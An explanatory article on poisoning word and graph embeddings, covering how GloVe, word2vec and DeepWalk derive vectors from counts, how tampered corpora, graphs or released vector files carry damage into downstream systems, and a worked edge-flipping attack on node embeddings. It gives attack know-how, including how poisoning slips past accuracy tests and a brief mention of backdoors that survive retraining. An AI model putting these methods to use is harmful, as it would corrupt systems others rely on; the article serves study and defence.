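# Poisoned word and graph embeddings and the systems that reuse them

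## How text and graph embeddings are made

An embedding maps each word, text or graph node to a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) so that similar items get similar vectors. A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as people connected by friendships or web pages connected by links. Programs handle numbers more easily than words or nodes, so many search, translation and classification systems use embeddings in their early stages. Training a good embedding takes a lot of text or a large graph, and developers often use one that somebody else has trained.

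Embedding poisoning is the deliberate corruption of word or graph vectors. The attacker changes the text or graph used to train the vectors, or changes the finished file, and this can affect programs the attacker has never seen. How much an attacker can achieve depends on how training turns text and edges into numbers.

### Vector tables and cosine similarity

The simplest kind of embedding is a table with one row per word. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, built such tables for the 400,000 most frequent words of a corpus, the body of text used for training. At 300 numbers per word, that makes 120 million numbers. A single entry rarely means anything to a human reader. The information lies in how rows compare with one another, and the usual comparison is cosine similarity:

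cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1. Vectors that point the same way score 1 whatever their lengths, and vectors at right angles score 0. If every vector has length 1, cosine similarity equals the dot product, and ranking words by similarity gives the same order as ranking them by distance. A word's nearest neighbours are the words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity with its own.

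Directions in the space also carry information. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) subtracted the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid", added the vector for "France", and found that the closest word to the result was "Paris".

### Learning from co-occurrence counts

Training needs no dictionary or labels. It relies on the distributional hypothesis that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. The training data are co-occurrence counts, which measure how often two words appear within a set number of words of each other in the corpus. Closer pairs usually get more weight. Pennington and colleagues used a window of ten words on each side and added 1/d to the count for a pair d words apart, so adjacent words added 1 and words five places apart added 0.2.

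Word2vec, a software package from Google, includes a training method called skip-gram. Skip-gram moves through the corpus one word at a time and adjusts that word's vector so that it better predicts the words around it. During training, every word has a word vector w, used when it is at the centre of the window, and a context vector c, used when it is a neighbour. The obvious formula for the probability of a neighbour would require a sum over the entire vocabulary at every training step, and Mikolov and colleagues put that sum at 100,000 to 10 million terms.

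Their way round this was negative sampling, which replaces the prediction with a test of real against fake. For each real pair of word and neighbour, the program draws k random words as fake neighbours and tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · c₁) + … + log σ(−w · cₖ)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The vector c belongs to the real neighbour, and c₁ to cₖ belong to the fakes. The first term grows as the dot product between the word and its real neighbour rises, and the other terms grow as the dot products with the fakes fall. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 fakes are useful for small datasets and that as few as 2 to 5 can be enough for large ones. They also discarded many occurrences of very common words, because seeing "France" near "the" is much less informative than seeing it near "Paris". When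 training ends, word2vec keeps the word vectors as the embedding and drops the context vectors.

GloVe, the method of Pennington and colleagues, starts from the other end. It first adds up all the co-occurrence counts and only then fits vectors to them. Its rationale is that ratios of co-occurrence probabilities separate meanings better than the probabilities themselves. In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to turn up near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which goes with both, the ratio was 1.36, and for "fashion", which goes with neither, 0.96. A ratio becomes a difference once one takes logarithms, and differences are easy to express with vectors. GloVe therefore looks for vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of the counts, by minimising

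Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + b′ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

over all pairs of words i and j. Xᵢⱼ is the co-occurrence count, and bᵢ and b′ⱼ are one adjustable number per word, which absorb the fact that some words are common everywhere. The weight f is zero for pairs that never occur together, rises with the count, and stays at 1 from a count of 100 upwards, so that neither rare accidents nor very frequent pairs dominate the fit. The published vector for each word is the sum of its word vector and its context vector.

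### The matrix behind skip-gram

Skip-gram never builds a table of counts, yet its result depends on one. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the best possible dot product is for any given pair. Suppose the window picks out N pairs of word and context in the whole corpus. The word w takes part in n(w) of them, the context c in n(c), and the two together make up n(w, c). If words fell at random, one would expect about n(w) · n(c)/N joint occurrences. Writing x for the dot product w · c, the part of the training objective that concerns this pair is

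n(w, c) · log σ(x) + k · (n(w) · n(c)/N) · log σ(−x)

Real occurrences pull x up through the first term. The fakes, which hit on c about as often as its frequency predicts, push x down through the second. The two balance where the derivative is zero, and solving for that point gives

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k, where PMI(w, c) = log [ n(w, c) · N / (n(w) · n(c)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which linguists used long before word2vec, is the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than chance would predict. It is zero for unrelated words, positive for words that occur together more often than chance predicts, and negative for words that do so less often. k is the number of fake pairs per real pair, and subtracting log k lowers every PMI value by the same amount.

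In a corpus of a million word-context pairs, a word that appears in 1,000 pairs and a context that appears in 2,000 would be expected to occur together twice by chance. If they occur together 40 times, the ratio is 20, the PMI is about 3.0 (using natural logarithms), and the best dot product with k = 5 is about 1.4. Forty more joint occurrences would raise it to about 2.0, and another forty to only about 2.4. Anyone who can add text to the corpus can change these counts, but because of the logarithm, each further addition raises the dot product by less.

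The values PMI(w, c) − log k form a huge matrix with a row for every word and a column for every context. Skip-gram training adjusts two much narrower matrices, the word vectors and the context vectors, to bring their product as close as possible to the huge one. This is matrix factorisation, and it is implicit because the program never writes out the huge matrix.

The formula is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce every cell. With fewer dimensions, training can only approximate the cells, and it fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones. Levy and Goldberg tested skip-gram on 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia with k = 5, and it ended 39.3% away from the best value of its objective with 100 dimensions and 7.13% away with 1,000. Pairs that never occur in the corpus have cells of minus infinity, because the formula takes the logarithm of zero. A common remedy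 is to replace every negative cell with zero, which discards a good deal of information but left the objective within 0.0001% of its best value. The theory therefore describes what training aims for better than it predicts the values of a particular 100-dimensional vector.

### First-order and second-order proximity

The Levy-Goldberg formula compares a word vector with a context vector, but a program that looks for related words usually compares two words' finished vectors. Those vectors can be close because the words often appear together, like "polar" and "bear" (first-order proximity), or because they appear among the same other words, whether or not they appear with each other (second-order proximity).

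"Horrible" and "terrible" have very high second-order proximity but hardly any first-order proximity. People use them in the same contexts but seldom side by side, because one would make the other redundant. In *Humpty Dumpty*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) found that "terrible" was among the three nearest neighbours of "horrible" in a 100-dimensional GloVe model trained on Wikipedia, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. When they ordered words by their PMI with "horrible" instead, "terrible" came 3,675th.

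The GloVe objective explains how that can happen. A word's vector depends on its whole row of counts, and if two words had identical rows, the objective would treat them identically and their vectors would end up very close even if the words never met in a sentence. GloVe's habit of adding the two vectors of each word brings in first-order proximity as well. Multiplying out the dot product of two such sums, for words u and v, gives

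(wᵤ + cᵤ) · (wᵥ + cᵥ) = (wᵤ · cᵥ + cᵤ · wᵥ) + (wᵤ · wᵥ + cᵤ · cᵥ)

The first bracket compares word vectors with context vectors, so it reflects how often u and v occur together (first-order proximity). The second compares word vectors with word vectors and context vectors with context vectors, and the accepted conjecture is that it reflects how often u and v occur with the same other words (second-order proximity). No one has a clean proof of the conjecture, but Schuster and colleagues tested it on 250,000 pairs of common words by computing both kinds of proximity directly from the counts. In GloVe, an equal mix of the two correlated best with the similarity of the trained vectors, at 0.56, against 0.47 for first-order proximity alone and 0.53 for second-order. For skip-gram vectors, which lack the context part, similarity correlated at 0.47 with second-order proximity and only 0.21 with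 first-order, using proximities computed from the matrix that Levy and Goldberg's theory prescribes. These correlations are moderate, so they show the general effect of the counts on the vectors but don't closely predict the similarity of any single pair.

### Random walks as sentences

*DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) uses random walks to turn a graph into sentences. Each walk starts at a node and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour, stopping after a fixed number of steps. Several walks start from every node. The walks are treated as sentences and the nodes as words, so skip-gram can run on them with no change to its logic. Part of the paper's case for borrowing from language is that, in a graph where a few nodes have very many edges and most have few, the frequencies of nodes in short walks follow the same kind of lopsided distribution as the frequencies of words in Wikipedia.

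The points above about counts also apply to graphs, where two nodes co-occur when they lie within a window of each other on a walk. This happens often if an edge or many short paths connect them. Nodes with similar neighbourhoods get similar vectors, so two people with the same friends can have vectors that are close together even if they do not know each other.

At each step, DeepWalk is equally likely to move to any neighbour of the current node. Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, objected that this fixes one notion of neighbourhood for every graph, when people may want two different ones. Nodes can be alike because they belong to the same tightly knit community, or because they play the same role, such as two hubs in distant communities. Node2vec makes the walk adjustable through two settings, p and q, which let the chances of the next step depend on the previous node as well as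 the current one. *Citation Recommendation using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) explains that a low p makes the walk more likely to return to the node it has just left, and a low q makes it more likely to move outwards. When both are 1, the walk is the same as DeepWalk's. According to Grover and Leskovec, walks that move far from the starting node bring out communities, while walks that stay near it bring out roles.

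Levy and Goldberg's matrix theory also applies to node embeddings trained with negative sampling. Their derivation doesn't cover the original DeepWalk, which Perozzi and colleagues trained with hierarchical softmax, an older shortcut that arranges the nodes as the leaves of a binary tree. *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization* (2017) proves that the negative-sampling versions of DeepWalk, node2vec and two related methods all factorise matrices with explicit formulas. One can compute DeepWalk's matrix directly from the edges, without taking any walks. Changing an edge affects a node embedding in roughly the way that changing a sentence in the training text affects a word embedding.

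### Static tables and contextual encoders

Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which are tables with one row per word, so "bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is about money or a river. A contextual encoder is a trained network that reads the whole sentence and computes a vector for "bank" that depends on the words around it. It can also do this for sentences that were not in its training text, while a table has no vector for a word without a row. Similarly, DeepWalk produces a table for the nodes of one particular graph, while a graph encoder can compute vectors for nodes added after training. An attacker can change one row of a table without changing the others, but an encoder uses the same weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) for every input, so changing them may affect any of its vectors. However, Schuster and colleagues note that contextual vectors,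 averaged over contexts, show relations much like those in static embeddings.

### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

Attacks on machine learning differ in when the attacker acts. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself, for example by misspelling words in an email to get it past a spam filter. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) distinguishes this from a poisoning attack, in which the attacker changes the data before training. Poisoning also covers direct changes to the weights or vectors of a released model. A poisoned model can give wrong results even on ordinary inputs.

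To create a backdoor, an attacker plants a hidden behaviour during training or in the released weights, then activates it later with a trigger, such as a rare word, a phrase or a small pattern of edges. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss the problem. Because a backdoor needs both steps, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, classes backdoors as attacks on both training and testing, separate from attacks on the training data alone. The survey also distinguishes targeted attacks, which aim at particular inputs, from untargeted ones, which aim to make the model worse in general.

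An attacker who poisons training data has to choose the changes before knowing their effect, which appears only after someone trains a model on the data. Testing every candidate change by retraining would take far too long. Attackers can instead use the matrix results to estimate from counts or edges where the vectors will go.

Attackers can often gain access to the corpus easily. Popular embeddings are trained on text from Wikipedia, Twitter and general web pages, which outsiders can edit or add to and which Schuster and colleagues consider poorly monitored. Goldblum and colleagues point out that it can be enough to put the text on the web and wait for a crawler to collect it, without sending anything to the victim. However, the attacker does not control how the victim filters the text, which training settings the victim picks or how much clean text surrounds the additions.

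Graphs are similarly open where members of the public create the edges. Bojchevski and Günnemann give the examples of spammers who create fake followers on social networks and of link farms, which are groups of web pages that exist to link to one another. Attackers can add edges from accounts they control much more easily than they can remove edges between strangers, a difference that researchers can overlook when they design theoretical attacks.

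The last point of access is the released file. Researchers have long shared trained vectors. Mikolov and colleagues compared their own vectors with earlier researchers' vectors downloaded from the web, and Pennington and colleagues put the GloVe vectors online with the code. Someone who can replace such a file, or publish an altered copy that others pick up, can write the desired numbers in directly without having to predict the result of training. The hard part is getting people to use the file and making the change survive any further training.

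## Why a reused embedding spreads damage

Programs that load the same embedding also load its errors. If an attacker has moved the vector for one word, every program that loads the embedding receives the moved vector. Whether this changes a program's behavior depends on how the program uses the vector.

### Ways to reuse an embedding

Many developers freeze the vectors, which means they train a new model that takes the vectors as input but doesn't change them. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) did this in *A New Pair of GloVes* when they tested new GloVe vectors on named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Other developers use the vectors as starting values for the first layer of a neural network and fine-tune them along with the rest of the network. A search engine may need no extra model, because it can look up a word's nearest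 neighbours directly, for example to add "physician" to a search for "doctor". Schuster and colleagues list other direct uses, such as judging whether an answer is related to a question.

Ready-made vectors are useful partly because labelled data are scarce. An entity recogniser can correctly classify a company's name that never appeared in its labelled examples, because the name's vector lies near those of other companies. But if an attacker moves that vector towards those of places, the damage reaches the recogniser because its labelled examples contain nothing to correct it.

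Some companies keep an embedding on a central server that supplies many models. In *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020), Leszczynski, May and colleagues warn that such sharing can quickly amplify the effect of any change in the vectors. *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (2018) demonstrated a similar risk with whole networks. Malicious feature extractors (networks that turn raw inputs into vectors) caused errors chosen by the attacker in systems for skin cancer screening, speech recognition, face verification and autonomous steering.

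### Static vectors in 2025 and 2026

Contextual encoders are now the usual choice where quality matters most, but they need much more computation than a static embedding table. According to *StaRSE* (2026), a paper on Russian sentence embeddings, static models remain attractive where memory, hardware or response time is limited. Carlson and colleagues trained new GloVe vectors because the 2014 ones had no entry for words such as "covid". They trained one set on Wikipedia and newswire text, and the other on about 220 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) from web pages, books and social media. Reddit, a forum where the public writes the posts, supplied 68.9 billion of those tokens.

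Developers also make static tables from contextual encoders. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) explains that Model2Vec, a program for this, passes each vocabulary word separately through a sentence encoder and stores the output as the word's vector. Model2Vec then shortens the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most. To embed a sentence, a program looks up its words and pools their vectors, without running the encoder again.

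*SwiftEmbed* (2025) describes a real-time service built on one such released table, Potion-base-8M, which has about 30,000 tokens. An error in the original encoder could in principle pass into the table and then into the service, even if the service's operators never run the encoder.

Developers also use static vectors to select training data for large language models. FastText, a text-classification library, averages the vectors for a document's words and word fragments, then applies a linear classifier to the result. *MiniCPM4* (2025) and *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) both describe using fastText filters to select web text for training, in part because fastText needs little computation.

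*MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports that, during development of a Turkish encoder, a fastText filter using off-the-shelf word vectors discarded legitimate short texts. The developers then used a larger model, BERT, to decide which documents to keep or discard, and trained fastText from scratch on about 480,000 of those decisions. The new filter agreed with BERT on 94.4% of an unseen batch and processed about 8,880 documents a second, while BERT processed 96.5 a second.

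Because this filter learned its own vectors, poisoned public vectors could not have affected it. A filter's mistakes spread instead through the text it selects. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a fastText filter trained to prefer question-and-answer text to ordinary web pages, and found signs that it had learned to treat news formatting as low quality. A language model trained on the filtered text would be trained on fewer news articles, whatever embedding it used.

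### One altered vector in three systems

Suppose a word has the two-dimensional vector e = (0.2, 0.9), and an attacker moves it to e′ = (0.9, 0.3). Three programs use the vector:

| Program | Before | After | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Classifier with weights (2, −1) and threshold 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | Decision flips |
| Lookup by cosine similarity to a target at (1, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.99 | Word moves very close to the target |
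| Program that uses only the second coordinate, with threshold 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Decision stays the same |

The classifier's score is w · e + b, where w holds its weights and b is a constant. After the attack the score is w · e′ + b. Subtracting one from the other gives

change in score = w · (e′ − e)

In the example, e′ − e is (0.7, −0.6), and the classifier's score rises by 2 × 0.7 + (−1) × (−0.6) = 2. The program that uses only the second coordinate has weights (0, 1), so its score falls by 0.6. Its score started 0.7 above the threshold, so its decision stays the same, but the margin shrinks to 0.1. The score of a classifier with weights (6, 7) would not change, because 6 × 0.7 − 7 × 0.6 = 0.

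Damage therefore spreads to systems whose weights point along the displacement and whose margins are smaller than the resulting change in score. Other words in the input can dilute this change. If the classifier averages the vectors of a ten-word sentence that contains the altered word once, the score rises by only 0.2, and a sentence that scored −0.5 stays negative. For a neural network, the slope of the output replaces w, and the rule is a good approximation only when the displacement is small. A direct lookup has no weights, and a target with a similarity of 0.99 is the nearest neighbour only if no other word scores higher.

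The rule also assumes that the classifier's weights stay the same. If its developers train it after the attack, they may arrive at different weights w′, and the change becomes

w · (e′ − e) + (w′ − w) · e′

Labelled examples that contain the altered word can make the second term offset some of the damage from the first. If those examples are rare or absent, other words largely determine the weights, and the second term offsets little of the damage.

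### Accuracy tests and fine-tuning

Suppose a test set has 10,000 sentences and the altered word occurs in 20 of them. Even if the attack makes the model wrong on all 20, accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. Developers could mistake this drop for the ordinary difference between two training runs.

Average scores can also stay about the same when entire embedding tables differ. Carlson and colleagues compared their 300-dimensional Wikipedia and newswire vectors with the 2014 ones on a standard entity-recognition test from 2003. The scores were 90.72 and 90.60 out of 100, though the training text had almost doubled and the vocabulary had gained more than 700,000 words. *The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2020) found something similar when it ran five algorithms on the same data with different random seeds. Node positions changed substantially for most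 of the algorithms, but node classification accuracy seemed robust.

Fine-tuning may repair an altered vector, but only as far as the new task requires. For a linear score, each training step moves the vector along w, because movement perpendicular to w doesn't change the score. Suppose the classifier in the example keeps its weights at (2, −1) and fine-tuning brings the score back from 1.5 to −0.5. The shortest correction moves the vector from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.1, 0.7). The classifier gives its old answer again, but the vector has not returned to (0.2, 0.9). The repair also affects only that developer's copy, so the lookup program still has the poisoned vector.

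Ordinary gradient descent does not update the embedding row of a word that never occurs in the fine-tuning data, so the row keeps the values the attacker gave it. Because an encoder shares weights across words, training on other text may still disturb a backdoor in it. Goldblum and colleagues report that a basic backdoor in a feature extractor could remain harmful when the user retrained only the last layer, but that retraining the whole network virtually eliminated it. Attackers have since designed backdoors to survive such retraining, including in language models.

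### What "it propagates" can mean

A claim that embedding damage propagates may mean any of five things, each of which needs its own test:

- The attack works against another embedding algorithm. An attacker who planned the change for GloVe also moves the word in word2vec. This is plausible because both depend on co-occurrence counts, but they weight the counts differently.
- The altered vectors disrupt another task. A vector that misleads a search engine may leave a sentiment classifier unaffected, as the linear rule shows.
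- The attack works on another dataset. The victim may train the embedding on different text or a different graph from the one the attacker studied, or train the downstream model on different labelled examples.
- The change survives fine-tuning. To test this, researchers have to measure the attack again after further training, with the developer's data and settings.
- The damage reaches items that the attacker did not target. Other words or nodes may move too, and researchers have to compare that movement with the variation between clean training runs.

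### Evidence from ordinary changes to the corpus

Before anyone deliberately poisoned word embeddings, researchers had measured how much the vectors depend on particular documents. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, were concerned about scholars who use nearest neighbours as evidence of what a community thinks. They used six small corpora, ranging from 3,666 to 331,635 documents: the sports and music pages of the *New York Times* for the year 2000, two Reddit forums, and the opinions of two US appeals courts.

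They tested skip-gram, GloVe and two methods that factorise a matrix of counts directly. For each method and corpus, they trained 50 models on the documents in a fixed order, 50 on the documents in shuffled order, and 50 on bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample contains as many documents as the corpus, drawn at random with replacement, so some documents appear several times and others not at all.

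Shuffling added little to the variation the algorithms produced on their own. Bootstrap sampling consistently increased it, though less for one of the count-based methods, which already varied a good deal because it discards frequent words at random. Sometimes two lists of a word's ten nearest neighbours had no word in common. With skip-gram on the opinions of the 9th Circuit court, one sample put "pregnancy" near "viability" and "abortion", and another put it near "incarceration" and "visit". Variation was greater in smaller corpora and when the researchers resampled whole documents instead of single sentences. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging similarities over about 20 bootstrap samples.

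These results show that the choice of documents matters, but they don't measure what one planted document can do. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the documents on average, a far larger change than most attackers could make, and the corpora were much smaller than those used to train public embeddings. The natural variation also helps an attacker hide. A change in a word's neighbours is weak evidence of tampering, because retraining on clean data changes them too.

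Rarity alone does not determine how much a word's embedding depends on individual documents. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) points out that the embedding of a rare word used in the same way across many documents may vary less between bootstrap samples than that of a common word concentrated in a few documents.

Leszczynski and colleagues measured how changes in embeddings affect downstream tasks. They trained embeddings on two copies of Wikipedia collected about a year apart, each with about 4.5 billion tokens, and froze the vectors. They then trained pairs of models on these vectors for sentiment analysis and entity recognition, and counted how often the two models in a pair disagreed. In one sentiment task, adding 1% more data to the embedding's training text could change 15% of the predictions. Some of those changes may be corrections, so the figure doesn't measure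 lost accuracy. Doubling the memory per word reduced disagreement by about 1.3 percentage points on average, until the benefit levelled off.

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, came closest to a method of attack, although their purpose was to explain bias. They wanted to know which documents make GloVe associate science with men and the arts with women. For each science or arts word c, they computed

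g(c) = average cosine similarity to male words − average cosine similarity to female words

Their measure of bias, the Word Embedding Association Test, takes the average g of the science words, subtracts the average g of the arts words, and divides by the standard deviation of g over both sets of words. A positive result means science words lie closer to male words than arts words do. The result was 1.14 for vectors trained on 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007.

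Retraining GloVe without each article in turn would have taken far too long. Brunet and colleagues instead used influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if its data changed slightly. A document adds its own co-occurrence counts to the total, so removing it means subtracting those counts. With everything except the word vectors held constant, the new vector of word i is approximately

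w̃ᵢ ≈ wᵢ − (1/V) Hᵢ⁻¹ [∇L(X̃ᵢ) − ∇L(Xᵢ)]

Xᵢ and X̃ᵢ are the word's row of counts before and after the removal, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The bracket is the change in the slope of the training error at the old vector, and Hᵢ measures how sharply the error curves there. Since each word has its own small Hᵢ, we can estimate each document's effect on the few dozen words in the bias test without retraining.

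To check the estimates, the researchers removed sets of documents and retrained, because random variation between runs would have hidden the effect of removing a single document. Estimated and actual bias correlated almost perfectly (r² of at least 0.985) on both the newspaper corpus and a smaller one from Simple English Wikipedia. Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, 0.07% of the newspaper corpus, reversed the direction of the bias. The bias changed significantly for 38 of the 40 sets chosen by the method, compared with 2 of 36 random sets.

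When Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 articles that most affected bias in GloVe vectors, less than 1% of the corpus, bias in vectors from another algorithm, word2vec, also fell, from 1.35 to 0.11. The word2vec vectors' accuracy on analogies based on pairs such as Madrid and Spain did not change significantly, so the usual test of overall quality would not have revealed the removal. The experiment measured similarities between vectors but did not test whether any downstream system changed its decisions.

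Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms, so a search for the listed words would have missed them. Many influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers". "Astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their groups, and rare words moved most, so a few well-chosen documents could shift them enough to change the group's average.

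An outsider can seldom delete newspaper articles and is more likely to add text. Brunet and colleagues derived a formula for finding the co-occurrence counts that would change the bias fastest, but it is undefined for pairs of words that never occur together in the corpus, so an attacker can't use it to choose sentences that would pair such words for the first time.

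## Corrupting node embeddings by changing edges, 2018 to 2021

By 2018, researchers had several ways to fool graph neural networks, which compute a node's vector from its own features and those of its neighbours. The attacker used the known labels of some nodes to find edge changes that pushed the network towards wrong answers. DeepWalk and similar methods learn from the edges alone, often before anyone has decided what the vectors are for. Researchers did not yet know whether an attacker could damage such an embedding without a labelled task to target.

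Two groups studied this at about the same time. In *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) attacked link prediction, the task of guessing which missing edges exist or will soon appear. Bojchevski and Günnemann attacked the embedding as a whole, and then particular nodes and edges.

### The attacker's problem

Bojchevski and Günnemann let the attacker flip a fixed number of edges, f. A flip adds an edge where there is none or removes one that exists. The victim then trains an embedding on the altered graph. The attacker wants the altered graph Â that

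maximises L(Â, Z\*), where Z\* is the table of vectors Z that minimises L(Â, Z)

L is the embedding's training error, or loss. The attacker chooses a graph to raise L, and the victim then trains the vectors to lower it, so the attacker has to compare graphs by the loss that remains after training. Cora, a citation network used as a test graph, has 2,810 nodes and about 3.9 million pairs of nodes where an attacker could add or remove an edge, far too many to test by retraining.

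Attackers often use the gradient instead, which measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in the data. This is difficult with DeepWalk because it samples random walks between reading the edges and computing the loss, and the sampling is not differentiable. An edge is also either present or absent, so a tiny change to it has no direct meaning.

### DeepWalk without the walks

The explicit matrix behind DeepWalk gets round the sampling. Let A be the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, and let D hold each node's degree (its number of edges) on the diagonal. P = D⁻¹A then contains the probability of each single step of a walk. DeepWalk with negative sampling factorises log(max(M, 1)), where

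M = vol(A)/(T · b) · (Σ Pʳ) D⁻¹, with r running from 1 to T

T is the window size, b is the number of fake neighbours per real one, and vol(A) is the sum of all degrees. The entry of Pʳ for nodes i and j is the probability that a walk from i is at j after r steps. Averaging over the window gives the chance of finding j near i, and dividing by j's share of all degrees compares that chance with how often walks visit j overall. The logarithm of M is therefore the PMI minus log b, as in Levy and Goldberg's theory for words, and taking the maximum replaces its negative values with zero.

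Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value, σ. The best K-dimensional embedding keeps the K strongest patterns. Its loss comes entirely from the patterns it discards:

L = √(Σ σₚ²), summed over every pattern p after the K-th

Bojchevski and Günnemann could calculate the loss after perfect training directly from the singular values of a matrix derived from the graph, without sampling walks or fitting vectors. This turned the two-level problem into an ordinary maximisation. For example, if the singular values are 5, 3 and 1, a two-dimensional embedding has a loss of 1, and an attack that shifts them to 4, 3 and 2 raises the loss to 2.

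### Estimating the effect of one flip

Recomputing the singular values for every candidate flip would still be slow. Bojchevski and Günnemann instead track the solutions of Au = λDu. Each solution consists of an eigenvector u, which assigns a number to every node, and an eigenvalue λ. The average of u over a node's neighbours equals λ times the node's own number. If λ is close to 1, neighbours have similar numbers. This happens, for example, when u is positive in one community and negative in another, with few edges between them.

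Flipping the edge between nodes i and j changes λ by approximately

Δλ = Δw(2uᵢuⱼ − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²))

where Δw is 1 for an added edge and −1 for a removed one. Suppose λ = 0.8 and the attacker adds an edge between nodes whose entries are 0.3 and 0.2. The formula gives 0.12 − 0.104 = +0.016, so the pattern gets slightly stronger. If the entries are 0.3 and −0.2, the new edge joins nodes on opposite sides of the pattern, and λ changes by −0.12 − 0.104 = −0.224. Entries in a real graph are usually much smaller, and the approximation works best for small changes.

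To estimate the loss from the eigenvalues, the attack first computes λ + λ² + … + λᵀ, with one term for each step in the window. For T = 5, the sum is about 2.69 at the original λ of 0.8. It rises to 2.83 after the first added edge and falls to 1.27 after the second. Dividing the sum's absolute value by the smallest degree in the graph gives an upper bound on a singular value of (Σ Pʳ)D⁻¹, and the attack uses these bounds to estimate the loss. It scores all candidate flips this way and makes the f flips with the highest scores. On the test graphs, calculating the eigenvalue changes took a few seconds.

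The estimate ignores the logarithm in DeepWalk's matrix, because no available method can calculate how the logarithm changes the singular values. It also scores each flip as if it were the only one, though periodically recalculating the eigenvalues did not help. Bojchevski and Günnemann tested the estimate on 20,000 random flips with a 32-dimensional embedding and found a correlation of 0.90 with the true loss. The correlation was 0.11 for an alternative attack that applied a gradient to the matrix.

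However, an embedding with a high loss can still be useful. The loss compares the vectors with the matrix of the poisoned graph, so it measures how badly that graph fits into K dimensions. A classifier may need only a few strong patterns, such as the division into communities, and the embedding can preserve these even as the loss rises.

### Damage to the whole embedding

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested the attack on the citation networks Cora and Citeseer and on PolBlogs, a network of links between 1,222 political blogs. After each attack, they retrained the embedding and trained a simple classifier on the new vectors. On PolBlogs, adding 6% more edges (about 1,000) reduced classification performance by more than 23% in the published paper, although an earlier draft gave the loss as 10%. On Cora, the attack did at most about 5% more damage than the strongest of the simple methods, such as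 removing edges between well-connected nodes.

They also found that choosing good edges to add was harder than choosing edges to remove. They got better results by adding a large batch of random edges and then using the removal scores to take most of them out.

To test whether an attack works when the attacker doesn't know the victim's algorithm, Bojchevski and Günnemann removed edges chosen for DeepWalk's matrix and gave the same damaged graph to six methods. Two were versions of DeepWalk, one fitted by SVD and one by skip-gram. The others included spectral embedding, which derives its vectors from eigenvectors of a closely related matrix; label propagation, which spreads known labels along edges without producing an embedding; and a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common graph neural network. The table shows the change in F1 score, a measure of classification performance, in percent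 after 500 edges were removed.

| Method | Cora, 6.3% of edges removed | Citeseer, 13.6% of edges removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepWalk (SVD) | −4.62 | −9.68 |
| DeepWalk (skip-gram) | −3.97 | −11.47 |
| node2vec | −3.48 | −10.24 |
| Spectral embedding | −4.57 | −4.57 |
| Label propagation | −8.95 | −6.27 |
| GCN | −2.33 | −8.61 |

Every method performed worse, so the attack transfers. But the losses are modest for the number of edges removed, and the method that lost the most on Cora uses no embedding. Some of the harm evidently comes from the missing edges rather than anything specific to DeepWalk.

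The GCN figures are also erratic. On Cora, the GCN lost 3.34% when the attack removed 250 edges but only 2.33% when it removed 500. With a simpler comparison method, it lost 6.33% at 250 edges and 0.64% at 500. Differences of a few percent for the GCN on Cora are therefore weak evidence that the attack found especially harmful edges. On Citeseer, the attack did more damage than the simpler method at both 250 and 500 edges.

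### Damage to chosen nodes and links

An attacker usually has a particular goal, such as getting one account classified as trustworthy. For such attacks, Bojchevski and Günnemann also estimate how a flip changes the eigenvectors, to predict the target node's new vector. They train a classifier on the clean vectors and use it to compute the target node's margin, which is the probability of its true class minus that of the most likely wrong class. The attack picks the flips that give the smallest margin, averaged over ten classifiers.

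They targeted each node in turn and allowed three more edge flips than the node had edges. On average, the attack caused 77.89% of targets to be misclassified, compared with 33.64% for random flips. Nodes with few edges were easier to misclassify. The simple methods never succeeded on nodes with very many edges, but the attack sometimes did.

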